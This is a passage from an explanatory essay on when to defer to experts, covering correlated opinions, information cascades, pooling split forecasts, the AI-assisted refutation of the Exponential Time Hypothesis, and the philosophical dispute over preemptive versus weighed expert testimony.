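Voters in real groups are seldom independent. If 51 of the 101 voters read the same newspaper columnist and vote as she recommends, she decides every vote. If she is right 60% of the time, so is the majority. Even 20 followers would do nearly as much damage. The majority would still almost always be right when she is, but when she is wrong, 51 of the other 81 voters must be right to outvote everyone else, which happens about a third of the time. Overall, the majority would be right about 73% of the time, slightly less often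 than a majority of 11 independent voters.

With experts, you often have only two or three opinions to go on. Say that two experts are each right 80% of the time, that you start at even odds, and that both say yes. The first expert's yes has a likelihood ratio of 4. What the second adds depends on how she reached her answer:

| How the second expert reached her answer | Likelihood ratio of her agreement | Your credence after both |
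|---|---|---|
| She judged the question separately | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 94% |
| She copies half the time and otherwise judges for herself | 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 | 86% |
| She always copies | 1/1 = 1 | 80% |

For the expert who copies half the time, the 0.9 is the chance that she agrees with the first expert when he is right. She copies him half the time and otherwise agrees only if her own judgement is right, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8. When he is wrong, the chance that she agrees is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If she disagrees, you know that she didn't copy him, so her disagreement counts as much as an independent expert's and puts you back at 50%.

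The ratio is 1 for followers who believe whatever their teacher believes. Goldman calls such a follower an undiscriminating reflector, because she would repeat her teacher's claim whether it was true or false. Adding more of these followers therefore adds no evidence for the claim.

According to Worsnip, Jennifer Lackey replied that experts are hardly ever like that, because they check at least some of each other's work and decide whether a claim deserves to be passed on. David Coady has also rejected Goldman's principle as a general rule. Checking makes a difference even when the checker has no opinion of her own. If a reviewer repeats every sound argument and catches half of the unsound ones, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. Combined with the first expert's yes, it raises your confidence to 89%, more than you would get from the colleague who copies half the time.

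Lackey's reply seems right about working scientists, but it supports a smaller increase in confidence than you would expect from the number of names on a statement. Reviewers of the same argument tend to catch the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones, so the hundredth reviewer adds far less evidence than the first.

Careful people can also copy each other because each is being sensible. Suppose doctors examine a patient one at a time and announce their diagnoses in turn, and each is 80% accurate on her own. If the first two say pneumonia, the third should say pneumonia even if her own examination points the other way, since two examinations outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third and is in the same position. A thousand doctors could agree on the strength of two examinations, and a listener should be 94% confident however many doctors agree. Economists call this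 an information cascade.

Experts who never speak to each other may still depend on the same instrument or data. If there is a 5% chance that a key measurement is wrong in a way that would mislead anyone who used it, there is about a 5% chance that the majority is wrong, whether you ask 100 experts or 100,000. To be more confident than that, you need someone who measured the same quantity in a different way.

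### Agreement that hides deference

An outsider can allow for copying only if he knows about it, and people often give reasons that conceal it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes doing this himself in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). In 2016 he was working on decision theory, the theory of rational choice, because he hoped it would help make advanced AI safe. When people asked why, he explained how decision theory would clarify what kinds of agent are possible, and so how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had first said that he was doing it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky was. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, had been arguing for well over a decade that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

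The longer explanation was true, and Benson-Tilsen still thinks it is useful. But a listener would have counted him as one more person who had independently worked out that decision theory mattered. If ten researchers give similar explanations, the listener seems to have ten people's arguments, but he has only Yudkowsky's judgement and ten people who found it plausible. Benson-Tilsen believes this is how the group came to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build the most dangerous systems, which he calls a correlated failure.

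He noticed the same habit in conversations about reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in having children. People raise an objection, concede that it doesn't hold up, stay uncomfortable and find another. He suspects many of them are following what they take to be the general opinion and are embarrassed to say so. He thinks following it is usually correct on a moral question you haven't examined. The harm comes from making up reasons, which makes the consensus look better supported than it is.

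His remedy is for people to keep deferring where they have to, but to say so and name the person they are following. Anyone who hears "I think so mainly because Yudkowsky does" can examine Yudkowsky's argument and check whether he really believes it.

Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, objected in the comments that people planning to spend their careers on the problem could have become experts on strategy themselves. He also blamed Yudkowsky for writing so confidently and for not discouraging people from deferring to him. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but that each of the big questions could take up a career. Dai's advice is probably better for someone with years to spend, but it is no use to an outsider trying to judge the field from what its members say. Knowing which members defer to which others helps that outsider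 a good deal.

People can make their opinions easier to combine by reporting two numbers. One is their own impression, which is the credence they would have from their own evidence and reasoning if they didn't know what anyone else thought. The other is their all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's opinions into account.

For example, three engineers inspect an old bridge, and each starts at 50% that it needs urgent repair. Anna's tests favour repair with a likelihood ratio of 4, Ben's point slightly against it with a ratio of 2/3, and Clara's favour neither side. They report in that order, and each treats the numbers already reported as independent evidence.

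| Engineer | Own impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 40% | 73% |
| Clara | 50% | 91% |

All the tests together give odds of 4 × 2/3 × 1, or 8 to 3, which is 73%. Clara is too confident because she counted Anna's tests twice, once from Anna and once through Ben. A journalist who heard only the engineers' all-things-considered views and took them to be independent would reach 99%, although two of the three engineers found no reason to repair the bridge. If he heard their impressions instead, he could multiply the odds and get 73%.

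The all-things-considered view is still the one to act on. The impression is for other people to use, and it's best to write it down before a discussion because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Reporting both also eases a conflict that Worsnip describes, in which a person may be right to defer, but a group whose members all defer to one another loses the advantage that Condorcet calculated.

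A field can also agree because of who chose to enter it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 chemistry students suspect that a common food additive is harmful. If 10% of them and 1% of the other students go on to study the additive, the field will have 20 members who suspect it is harmful and 8 who don't. A survey taken before any of them had done an experiment would find that 71% of specialists suspect the additive is harmful. People who come to disagree with their colleagues may also leave, which makes the field look even more united.

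The percentage is therefore weak evidence, though this doesn't show that the additive is safe. It would be more useful to know how many specialists changed their minds after they started work, and in which direction. If half of the eight unconcerned researchers became worried and none of the worried ones relaxed, that would be stronger evidence than the original 71%.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

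Researchers can share a mistaken belief even in a field with very high standards of proof. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, and one of its central problems is 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, you have a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "Anna comes, or Ben comes, or Clara stays at home", and you must find out whether any set of choices satisfies them all. With n yes-or-no choices, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which states that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps. In other words, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth.

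On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c can work. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Computers have checked proofs from both companies, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, drew attention to a simpler one. Fortnow accepted the result within days without verifying the proof himself.

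Almost everyone in the field had believed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note from two years earlier in which he called ETH "widely believed" and listed his reasons. Many people had tried to find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT and failed. He regretted that ETH had no theorem behind it like the one behind P ≠ NP, the more famous conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly. By that theorem, if 3-SAT had a fast algorithm, so would thousands of other problems for which people have failed to find one. His last reason was that he thought ETH was true.

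These reasons help explain why the experts' agreement was weaker evidence than their number suggested. Hundreds of theorists believed ETH, but mostly for the same reason, that nobody had found a better algorithm. Their failures were partly independent, since they tried different things. But they had read the same textbooks and knew the same techniques, so if one of them overlooked an approach, the others were likely to overlook it too.

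Theorists had proved that many other problems were hard if ETH, or a stronger version called SETH, was true. One of these problems is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one piece of text into another. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that no algorithm can compute it much faster than the standard method "unless SETH is false", a condition they included in their paper's title. The theorem still holds, but since SETH is false, it is no longer a reason to believe that edit distance is hard. As Fortnow points out, the conclusions drawn from ETH and SETH may still be true for other reasons.

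Suppose that in 2024 an outsider gave SETH a 90% chance of being true, and thought that if it was false, edit distance still had a 50% chance of being hard. He should have been 95% sure that edit distance was hard (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). After October 2026, he should have been only 50% sure. An outsider who had heard only that computer scientists had shown edit distance to be hard would have had no reason to expect such a drop. So it helps to ask an expert whether a result is proved outright or depends on an assumption, and how sure she is of that assumption.

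Experts in this field would have told you that assumptions like SETH could be false. Ten years before the refutation, in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH and similar assumptions, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. He was replying to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had complained that journalists oversell results that rely on these assumptions. Experts stated the assumptions in their papers, but public accounts of the results tended to leave them out.

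In the month ETH was refuted, AI refuted two other conjectures about hard problems that Gasarch's note had also endorsed. He had favoured the Unique Games Conjecture too, which turned out to be true, so he scored himself one out of four. That record probably makes the field look worse than it is, because false conjectures of this kind are likely to be settled first. Refuting a claim that a problem is hard takes only one fast algorithm, whereas proving it means ruling out every possible algorithm, as Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity (2018).

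Some beliefs that the field held without proof have since been proved. In November 2026 both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). He also recalls the old problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass. For a long time people were sure, correctly, that this was impossible, though they had no proof and no idea what one would look like.

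An outsider still shouldn't ignore what a field assumes. *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (Barak, 2012) warned against refusing to believe anything without a proof, and repeated Scott Aaronson's remark that in other sciences P ≠ NP would by now be a law of nature. In 2024 it was reasonable to give the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) a 90% probability, but not to give it 99.9% because so many able people agreed.

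The error was also smaller than it sounds. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A programmer who had deferred to the experts and stopped looking for a quick way to solve large 3-SAT problems with this kind of guarantee would have lost nothing.

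In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells his readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. His one missed forecast from 2016 is little reason to dismiss this one. But this forecast is partly about AI, and a complexity theorist's knowledge covers only the part about P versus NP.

### When the experts are split

In the 2018 post, Fortnow discussed the complexity theorist Ryan Williams's estimate of a 20% chance that P = NP. Fortnow thought this was "nearly 20% too high". Both men know the subject far better than almost anyone else, and they had much the same evidence. An outsider who wants a single estimate has several ways to get one.

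The simplest is to average. If Fortnow's own figure was 0.1%, the average is about 10%. Averaging has a useful guarantee when you score forecasts by their squared error, as the Brier score does. Whatever happens:

average of the experts' scores − score of their average = average of (each expert's probability − the mean probability)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so averaging the experts' forecasts always scores at least as well as picking an expert at random would on average, although it may score worse than the better expert. If one expert says 80% and another 40%, their average of 60% scores 0.04 better than the two experts do on average, whether or not the event happens.

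Another method, geometric pooling, combines two experts' probabilities for a yes-or-no claim by multiplying their odds together and taking the square root. For Williams and Fortnow it gives about 1.6%, less than a sixth of the average. The gap is this large because geometric pooling gives more weight to extreme numbers. If one expert says 0%, the result is 0%, whatever anyone else thinks. Giving extreme numbers this much weight makes sense if you trust an expert to tell 1% from 0.1%, but hardly anybody has a record that would show this. Averaging is safer when an extreme number may be overconfident, though it also gives a lot of weight to a careless 20%.

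For less extreme opinions, the choice of method matters less. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two epidemiologists, Amira and Benito, who are asked whether the next flu pandemic will come in 2019. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no, while Benito gives 20% to yes and 60% to no. Neither pair adds up to 100%, a common fault in real people's estimates, so you have to correct the numbers as well as combine them.

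You can add the same amount to both of an expert's numbers to make them sum to 100%, which turns Amira's yes into 70% and Benito's into 30%. Or you can scale both up in proportion, which gives 83% and 25%. Pettigrew proves that it makes no difference whether you repair or combine first if you pair the first repair with averaging, or the second with geometric pooling. With 40% of the weight on Amira, the first pairing gives 46% and the second just under 50%. In practice it would be better to ask Amira what she meant.

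Experts with different track records should get different weights. When experts answer yes or no independently, the weights are their likelihood ratios. If you start at 50%, one expert who is right 90% of the time and says yes slightly outweighs two who are right 70% of the time and say no, since 9 divided by (7/3)² gives odds of about 1.7 to 1 for yes, or a credence of 62%. A third dissenter who is also right 70% of the time would lower your credence to 41%. If one of the two original dissenters had just copied the other, they would count as one, and your credence would be 79%.

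It's hard to know how much weight to give each expert, because few have made enough scorable predictions to reveal a moderate difference in skill. When you have only an impression of who is better, it's wise to keep the weights nearly equal, because the expert who seems more reliable is often the one who agrees with you.

According to Worsnip, Michael Huemer concludes that ordinary people should suspend judgement when experts are widely divided. Huemer argues that if people who have spent their lives on a question can't reach agreement, the available evidence must make it very hard to answer, and a layperson who tries to work it out alone is even less likely to succeed. Worsnip adds that people shouldn't pick the experts whose view they hoped was right.

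Huemer's advice suits a case like the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In 1976 two mathematicians separately found a fast method that never gives a route more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that some theorists then thought 1.5 was the best possible guarantee and others disagreed. In 2020 four researchers improved the guarantee by 1/10³⁶, which showed that 1.5 was not the best possible. During those 44 years, an outsider had no good way to choose a side and didn't need to.

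Suspending judgement shouldn't mean going to 50%, though. An outsider who gave P = NP an even chance because Williams and Fortnow disagree would be far more confident in it than either of them. It is more sensible to stay within the range of the experts' probabilities without saying which expert is right. People also have to act on some questions that divide experts, such as whether to have an operation, and to decide they need at least a rough probability.

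Which rule to use depends on why the experts differ. Suppose again that one expert says 80% and the other 40%, and that both began at 50%:

| What you know about the two experts | What to do | Your credence |
|---|---|---|
| They studied the same evidence and seem equally good at judging it | Average | 60% |
| They studied the same evidence, but the one who says 80% has a much better record | Average with, say, three quarters of the weight on her | 70% |
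| Each found separate evidence | Multiply the likelihood ratios (4 × 2/3) | 73% |
| You can't tell why they differ or who is better | Suspend judgement, and check whether your decision would be the same at 40% as at 80% | Between 40% and 80% |

An outsider can sometimes learn more by finding a part of the dispute he can check. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, had heard well-informed people disagree about whether AI was close to a ceiling or a few years from surpassing humans. He put off forming an opinion until he saw an AI make progress on something he knew from experience was hard (von Hippel 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). He published a challenge from his old area of physics, and Anthropic's Claude met it about a month later. Some sceptics had been confident that such models would never do impressive work in physics, and he could now see for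 himself that they were wrong about that.

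## Replacing your own judgement or weighing it

Matt von Hippel could test part of the dispute about AI for himself. Few people can do that, but most have some reasons of their own before they hear from an expert, such as an article they read, a symptom they noticed, or a feeling that the claim can't be true. Philosophers disagree about what you should do with those reasons once the expert has spoken. On the preemption view, the expert's judgement replaces them. On the total evidence view, it is strong evidence that you weigh with everything else you know.

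### The case for replacing it

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, developed the idea of preemption for laws and orders, and Linda Zagzebski (2012) extended it to belief. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She may also be in a hurry and worried about a fine, but she leaves both out of her decision. Zagzebski thinks you should likewise believe what an expert believes, and leave your own reasons out, if you have done your honest best to get at the truth and judge that you are more likely to be right by believing the expert than by working the question out yourself.

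Raz supported preemption with an argument about track records. Suppose you know that someone is right more often than you are. You could still form your own view on each question and give hers extra weight when you disagree. You would then make mistakes only as often as she does in the cases where the extra weight changes your answer to hers, but as often as before in the rest. To do as well as she does, you have to follow her every time.

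Suppose you and an expert each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. You get 70 right, she gets 90 right, and your errors are independent of hers. You are both right in 63 cases and both wrong in 3. You disagree in the other 34, and she is right in 27 of them. Your final score depends on whose answer you choose in those 34 cases.

| What you do when you disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
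| Override her every time | 70 |
| Override her half the time, at random | 80 |
| Never override her | 90 |
| Override her in five cases and turn out right in four | 93 |
| Override her only in the seven cases where she is wrong | 97 |

You gain a point for each correct override and lose one for each wrong override. Your own judgement therefore helps only if you can pick cases in which you are right more than half the time. You are right in about one in five of the 34 disagreements, so you need a way to tell which ones those are.

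Zagzebski also describes an experiment that compared people with rats. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, as if they could tell when red was coming, and so are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Weighing can also go wrong because you do it with the same judgement that may have misled you. Lackey, presenting the opposing side's case, imagines being bad at noticing sexism and having a colleague who is very good at it. If she weighed the colleague's opinion of a remark against other considerations, she would be relying on her own poor judgement to assess them.

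In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives a different argument, which he thinks is the most promising. Fred sees some widgets that look red, and then a colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. They may still be red, but the way they look no longer counts as evidence. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict likewise stops a layperson's reasons from counting as evidence. If the expert has already considered everything you know about the question and judged it more skilfully than you can, then adding your reasons to her verdict will shift your credence slightly, and the shift is probably a mistake.

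He says the argument fails if you have reason to think that you know something relevant that she doesn't, that she is relying on matters outside her subject, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

### Huemer's argument against judging for yourself

Michael Huemer tells laypeople to suspend judgement when experts are split, and argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that they usually shouldn't assess the first-order evidence when experts agree either. He compares professors, who routinely tell students to think controversial issues through for themselves, with someone who tells a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself. Few people would give the friend that advice, and Huemer suspects there is no relevant difference between the two cases.

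If you study the arguments on an issue that the experts have settled and reach their conclusion, you are no more likely to have a true belief than if you had just accepted it. If you reach the opposite conclusion, they are probably right, since they know more and have spent longer on the question. If you can't decide, you have probably missed a chance to believe something true.

Huemer also asks professors to imagine a student who studies ethics thoroughly and then tells them that moral statements only express attitudes and can't be true or false. Few professors would adopt this view just because the student had reached it. If his careful thinking isn't a good enough reason for them to accept the view, it is hard to see why it should be good enough for him.

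One compromise is to study the evidence anyway and give your own impression a small weight. Huemer replies that, beside many experts, a layperson's impression deserves so little weight that forming it isn't worth the trouble, and that people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. The point about this tendency is a good one, but his comparison with measuring instruments is less convincing. If one device is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and you can use only one, you should use the first. But someone listening to an expert can often use both the expert's judgement and their own. If the two devices' errors are independent and they give the same reading, that reading is right 86% of the time.

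Huemer allows some exceptions. Nobody has published expert opinions on most private decisions, so you have to think about those yourself. You may also do better than the experts if you have evidence that bias has kept them from seriously assessing the arguments. It isn't enough that they might be biased, because you might be too. Most philosophers recommend thinking for yourself, so Huemer's rule seems to count against his own paper. He answers that he is writing for the experts, who must judge some arguments on their merits before anyone can defer to them. A layperson who follows the rule still has to work out who the experts are, whether they agree and whether they are biased, and she can't settle all of that by deferring.

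### The case for weighing it

Lackey thinks preemption gives too much power to anyone you trust. Suppose you regard your pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells you that women are morally inferior to men. If his judgement replaces your reasons, everything you know about men and women stops counting, and it becomes rational to believe him. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's teachers are more reliable than she is, because the group taught her the beliefs she uses to judge them.

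Zagzebski anticipated part of this objection. She says that if your doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for as long as you live, you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority, because you are surer that you shouldn't take the pills than that the doctor is a good guide to your health. Lackey replies that this is just weighing, since you compared the doctor's word with what you already knew and went with what you knew. Lackey also asks how the advice could strike you as crazy, since you can only see that it is crazy by using knowledge you were supposed to set aside in favor of the doctor's word.

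If two authorities contradict each other and you aren't allowed to weigh one against the other, you have no way to choose. And if an authority you have followed for years turns out to be a fraud, you may have very little to fall back on, because you had no reason to collect other evidence or listen to her critics.

Lackey recommends treating experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, often hear experts from both sides and aren't told to treat any one expert's testimony as final. An adviser should be able to explain her reasons and answer questions, and Lackey thinks a layperson can judge how well she does this even when he can't judge whether she is right. These skills matter in a hospital, where a patient who feels ignored may reject good advice. But they are a weaker guide to accuracy, because a quack can also listen patiently and explain clearly.

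Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* recounts a case from Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), in which an American gynaecologist used his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Suppose a patient objects, and the doctor assures her that this is standard practice. If his word replaces her own reasons, she seems to have no grounds left for believing that he is assaulting her.

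### The preemptionists' replies

Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's answer about the pills doesn't work. If the doctor's word has cancelled your medical reasons, you can't use them to dismiss the doctor, just as Fred can't disprove the red lamp by pointing out how red the widgets look. Grundmann proposes instead that an expert's word cancels only the reasons that belong to her subject. You can still use what you know about logic, other subjects and what other experts think.

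He tests this on eight outrageous statements. If a forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, you can reject the forecast because potatoes grow underground and the wind is unlikely to lift them. If five friends share a bill of €242 and one calculates that each owes €450, you can reject his answer because a share can't be larger than the whole. You can refuse the 4,000 pills because you would have heard if doctors ever prescribed so many.

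By Grundmann's count, a layperson can reject six of the eight. The exceptions are the pills and the pastor, when the listener lives in a community cut off from other experts. Grundmann accepts that this listener should believe them, since rational beliefs are sometimes false. That is hard to accept. His conclusion also depends on a doubtful line between subjects. Most people who refused the pills would be thinking that so much medicine could kill them, not about what other doctors prescribe, and it isn't clear whether that thought is medical knowledge or common sense.

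Grundmann is more convincing when he warns against trusting the feeling that a claim is absurd. Suppose you tied a rope tightly around the equator and then made it 12 metres longer. Most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be 1.9 metres all the way round. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and lets the contestant switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, although switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3.

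This matters for Lackey's proposed policy of following the expert except when you are certain she is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, and that ignorance of a subject can make them certain. Suppose you felt certain in 10 of your 34 disagreements with the expert, and were right in three of those 10. You would finish with 86 right answers instead of 90.

In response to the gynaecologist case, Hexsel points out that preemption applies to what an expert believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he tells his patient. If he has already begun to assault her, she has plenty of reason to think he is lying. This saves the principle, but she can conclude that he is lying only by trusting what she has seen and felt over a doctor's statement about medical practice. A patient who learns to defer should therefore also learn that she may trust her own experience in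 this way.

Lackey's cases also involve a single bad expert. Worsnip points out that it is hard to imagine most of the genuine experts in a field agreeing on something absurd, and that if they did, it might still be right to believe them. It is harder to settle whether you may ever reject the view of a whole field than whether you may reject one doctor's prescription.

### When you and the expert agree

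Critics of preemption also object to what it requires when the expert confirms what you already thought. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) names Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among these critics. It extends the dispute over preemption to advice from AI systems and favours weighing that advice.

Suppose you have read about Alpine plants and think the purple flowers in a meadow are gentians. A botanist then tells you they are. On the preemption view, you should now believe it only because she does. Dormandy objects that you would be giving up a good reason. If the botanist later turned out to be a fraud, your reading would still support the belief, but by then you might have forgotten what you read.

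Jäger makes a related objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*. As Brown (2024) summarises it in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, learning that an authority holds your belief for the same reasons is evidence that your reasons are good, so you should attend to them rather than set them aside. Doing so may also help you understand the subject better. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) counts understanding among the goods that make someone an authority, along with true belief and knowledge.

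Grundmann replies that a layperson who gets the right answer may have been lucky, so it is safer to base the belief on what the expert says. He thinks you can believe the expert first and gain understanding later, by practising reasoning your way to her conclusion. If you regularly reach the conclusions she does, you have become an expert and can rely on your own reasons.

You and the expert agree on 66 of the 100 questions and are right on 63 of those, so you should be 95% confident when you agree. She is right on 27 of the 34 where you disagree, so there you should be 79% confident in her answer. You still give her answer every time, as the preemption view recommends, but comparing it with your own helps you judge how far to trust it. Your Brier score would be 0.084, slightly better than the 0.090 you would get by being 90% confident every time.

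Dormandy would count your reasons when they support the expert but give them no weight when they oppose her. With these numbers, that makes you overconfident, because you would be 95% confident in 66 cases and 90% confident in 34, or nearly 94% on average, but right only 90% of the time. So if you become more confident when your reasons support the expert, you have to become less confident when they oppose her.

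### Which view is more accurate

These gains depend on your errors being independent of the expert's. Suppose instead that you read the same evidence she did, but less carefully, and reach her answer three times in four whether she is right or wrong. You would still be right 70% of the time (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70). But she would be right 90% of the time whether or not you agreed with her, so your opinion would add no information to hers. Much of the dispute between the two views is about which of these situations laypeople are usually in.

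In this second situation, someone who weighs all their evidence correctly reaches the same credence as the preemptionist. You can consider a reason and find that it has a likelihood ratio of 1 once you know the expert's verdict, because she has already counted it. Grundmann and Hexsel both argue that if you give your own reasons any weight, you must end up with a different credence from the expert's, but this wrongly assumes that your reasons always add something. Lackey seems right to argue, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

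If accuracy is all that matters, both views also leave something out. Preemption is exactly right only if you are certain that the other person is a better judge of this question than you are, which you hardly ever are. If she has seen all your evidence, a sensible rule is:

your new credence = P(she is the better judge) × her credence + P(she isn't) × your old credence

Suppose an expert gives a claim 90% and you had given it 20%. If you are 95% sure she is the better judge, you should move to about 87%. If you are only 60% sure, you should move to 62%. The total evidence view allows for this uncertainty, but its defenders don't usually specify how much weight to give the expert, so a person who moved from 20% to 30% could claim to be following it.

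The same approach makes sense of the 4,000 pills. If you should follow anyone you regard as a better judge, you can comply either by following her or by no longer regarding her as the better judge of this question. If you are 99% sure that your doctor knows best about treatments, and 99.9999% sure that you shouldn't take 4,000 pills an hour, you should give up the belief you hold less firmly. She may have misspoken or confused you with somebody else. But you need good grounds for being so sure, so you can't stop deferring to an expert just because you dislike her answer. Neither view explains how to recognise good grounds or how to find an expert.

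### When you cannot judge the evidence at all

Some people can't assess the evidence at all. Worsnip describes a layperson without the training to understand climate data who tries to use it to work out for himself whether human activity is warming the planet. Worsnip thinks this is a mistake even if the layperson happens to get the right answer. A layperson who leaves the data alone isn't irrationally ignoring evidence, because you aren't rationally required to draw conclusions from evidence you can't assess. The experts' agreement may be the only evidence he can responsibly use.

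The two views give the same advice to someone who can only guess. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and your answers are no better than coin tosses. You will disagree with her on half the questions, and she will be right in 90% of those disagreements, so your opinion should get no weight. Lackey concedes that people are sometimes "so out of our depth that deference is nearly guaranteed". Brown concludes that patients depend heavily on their doctors whichever view is right.

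Grundmann cites research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning suggesting that people who are bad at something tend to think they are good at it. Brown reports evidence that novices are poor at recognising when an expert's judgement is better than theirs. Worsnip describes a defence of strict deference based on this weakness. On this view, an ideal reasoner could give her own judgement the small weight it deserves, but people who overrate themselves may do better with a simple rule to ignore it. To find out whether you need the rule, you can ask whether anybody has ever marked your answers to similar questions. If nobody has, your confidence in them is very weak evidence that they are right.

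### Moral questions

Philosophers disagree more about deference on moral questions, even when everyone accepts the facts. Suppose a man knows what his mother's illness will involve, what her care would cost and what she wants, and still can't decide whether he has a duty to look after her at home. If he did it only because a wise friend told him he should, many people would feel that something was missing. They wouldn't feel this if he relied on a nurse for the dose of his mother's medicine.

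Worsnip reports that Julia Driver, Sarah McGrath and Alison Hills think moral deference is generally not required, or not even permissible, while Paulina Sliwa, David Enoch and Eric Wiland think it can be. A common objection is that a person who defers may do the right thing without seeing why it is right, and so won't know what to do when the circumstances change. McGrath argues that ethics has no undisputed, independent check for telling who the experts are.

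Sliwa defends moral advice because it can end your reflections. The son may be looking for an excuse not to take his mother in, and more thinking would give him more chances to find one. A friend with nothing at stake may judge better, even if she knows no more about ethics than he does. This seems a good reason to give her opinion a lot of weight, but it doesn't make her a general authority on morals, which is what the pastor's followers think he is. Even Hexsel, who defends preemption, exempts philosophers from it, because he doubts that most of them have a substantial number of true beliefs about the questions they study.

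The son can also ask his friend for her reasons. A layperson might not understand a climate scientist's reasons, but most adults can follow an argument about what a son owes his mother and notice whether it fits their own case. Deferring permanently is therefore a greater loss in ethics than in climate science, because he would be giving up reasoning he is able to do.

### What the two views would have you do

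In most situations the two views lead to the same advice, or nearly the same:

| Situation | If her judgement replaces yours | If you weigh it |
|---|---|---|
| You have no view of your own | Adopt her credence | Adopt her credence, if you trust her |
| She has already considered all your reasons | Adopt her credence | Stay at or very close to her credence |
| You know something relevant that she doesn't | Take it into account | Take it into account |
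| You reached the same answer separately | Stay at her credence | Become more confident |
| Her claim seems absurd | Look for grounds outside her subject, or doubt that she is an expert on it | Let what you know outweigh her word, if it is strong enough |
| She turns out to be a fraud | Go back to reasons you had set aside, if you remember them | Fall back on the reasons you kept |

Replacing your judgement with an expert's and weighing the two rarely lead to different yes-or-no answers. If your errors are independent, you should side with the expert in all 34 disagreements on either view, unless you can tell your good answers from your bad ones. To outweigh someone who is right 90% of the time, you have to be right more than 90% of the time on similar questions. Feeling 90% sure isn't enough, since the national security officials who felt that sure were right only about 60% of the time.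 A layperson with that record who overrode the expert would be right about one time in seven.

People reach that level on some questions. A patient knows better than any doctor whether he is in pain. If his doctor mentions a knee operation he never had, he can be almost certain she has the wrong file, however much more medicine she knows. These cases are uncommon, but some matter a great deal, as they did for the gynaecologist's patients.

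If you think you are also good at spotting experts' mistakes on their own subjects, you can test this by recording each time you override one and checking later who was right. Being right four times out of five would be encouraging, but somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well almost one time in five. Until your list is much longer, it is better to tell the expert what is bothering you and see whether she changes her mind.

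## When to hold a view most experts reject

Telling an expert what is bothering you takes a few minutes and may settle the matter, but sometimes you know a field's reasons and still think most of its members are wrong. In 2017 two writers gave nearly opposite advice about this. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, told people to side with the experts almost every time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose judgement Benson-Tilsen had followed into decision theory, argued in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* that institutions full of able people often fail, and that an outsider can sometimes tell where.

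### Lewis's case for modesty

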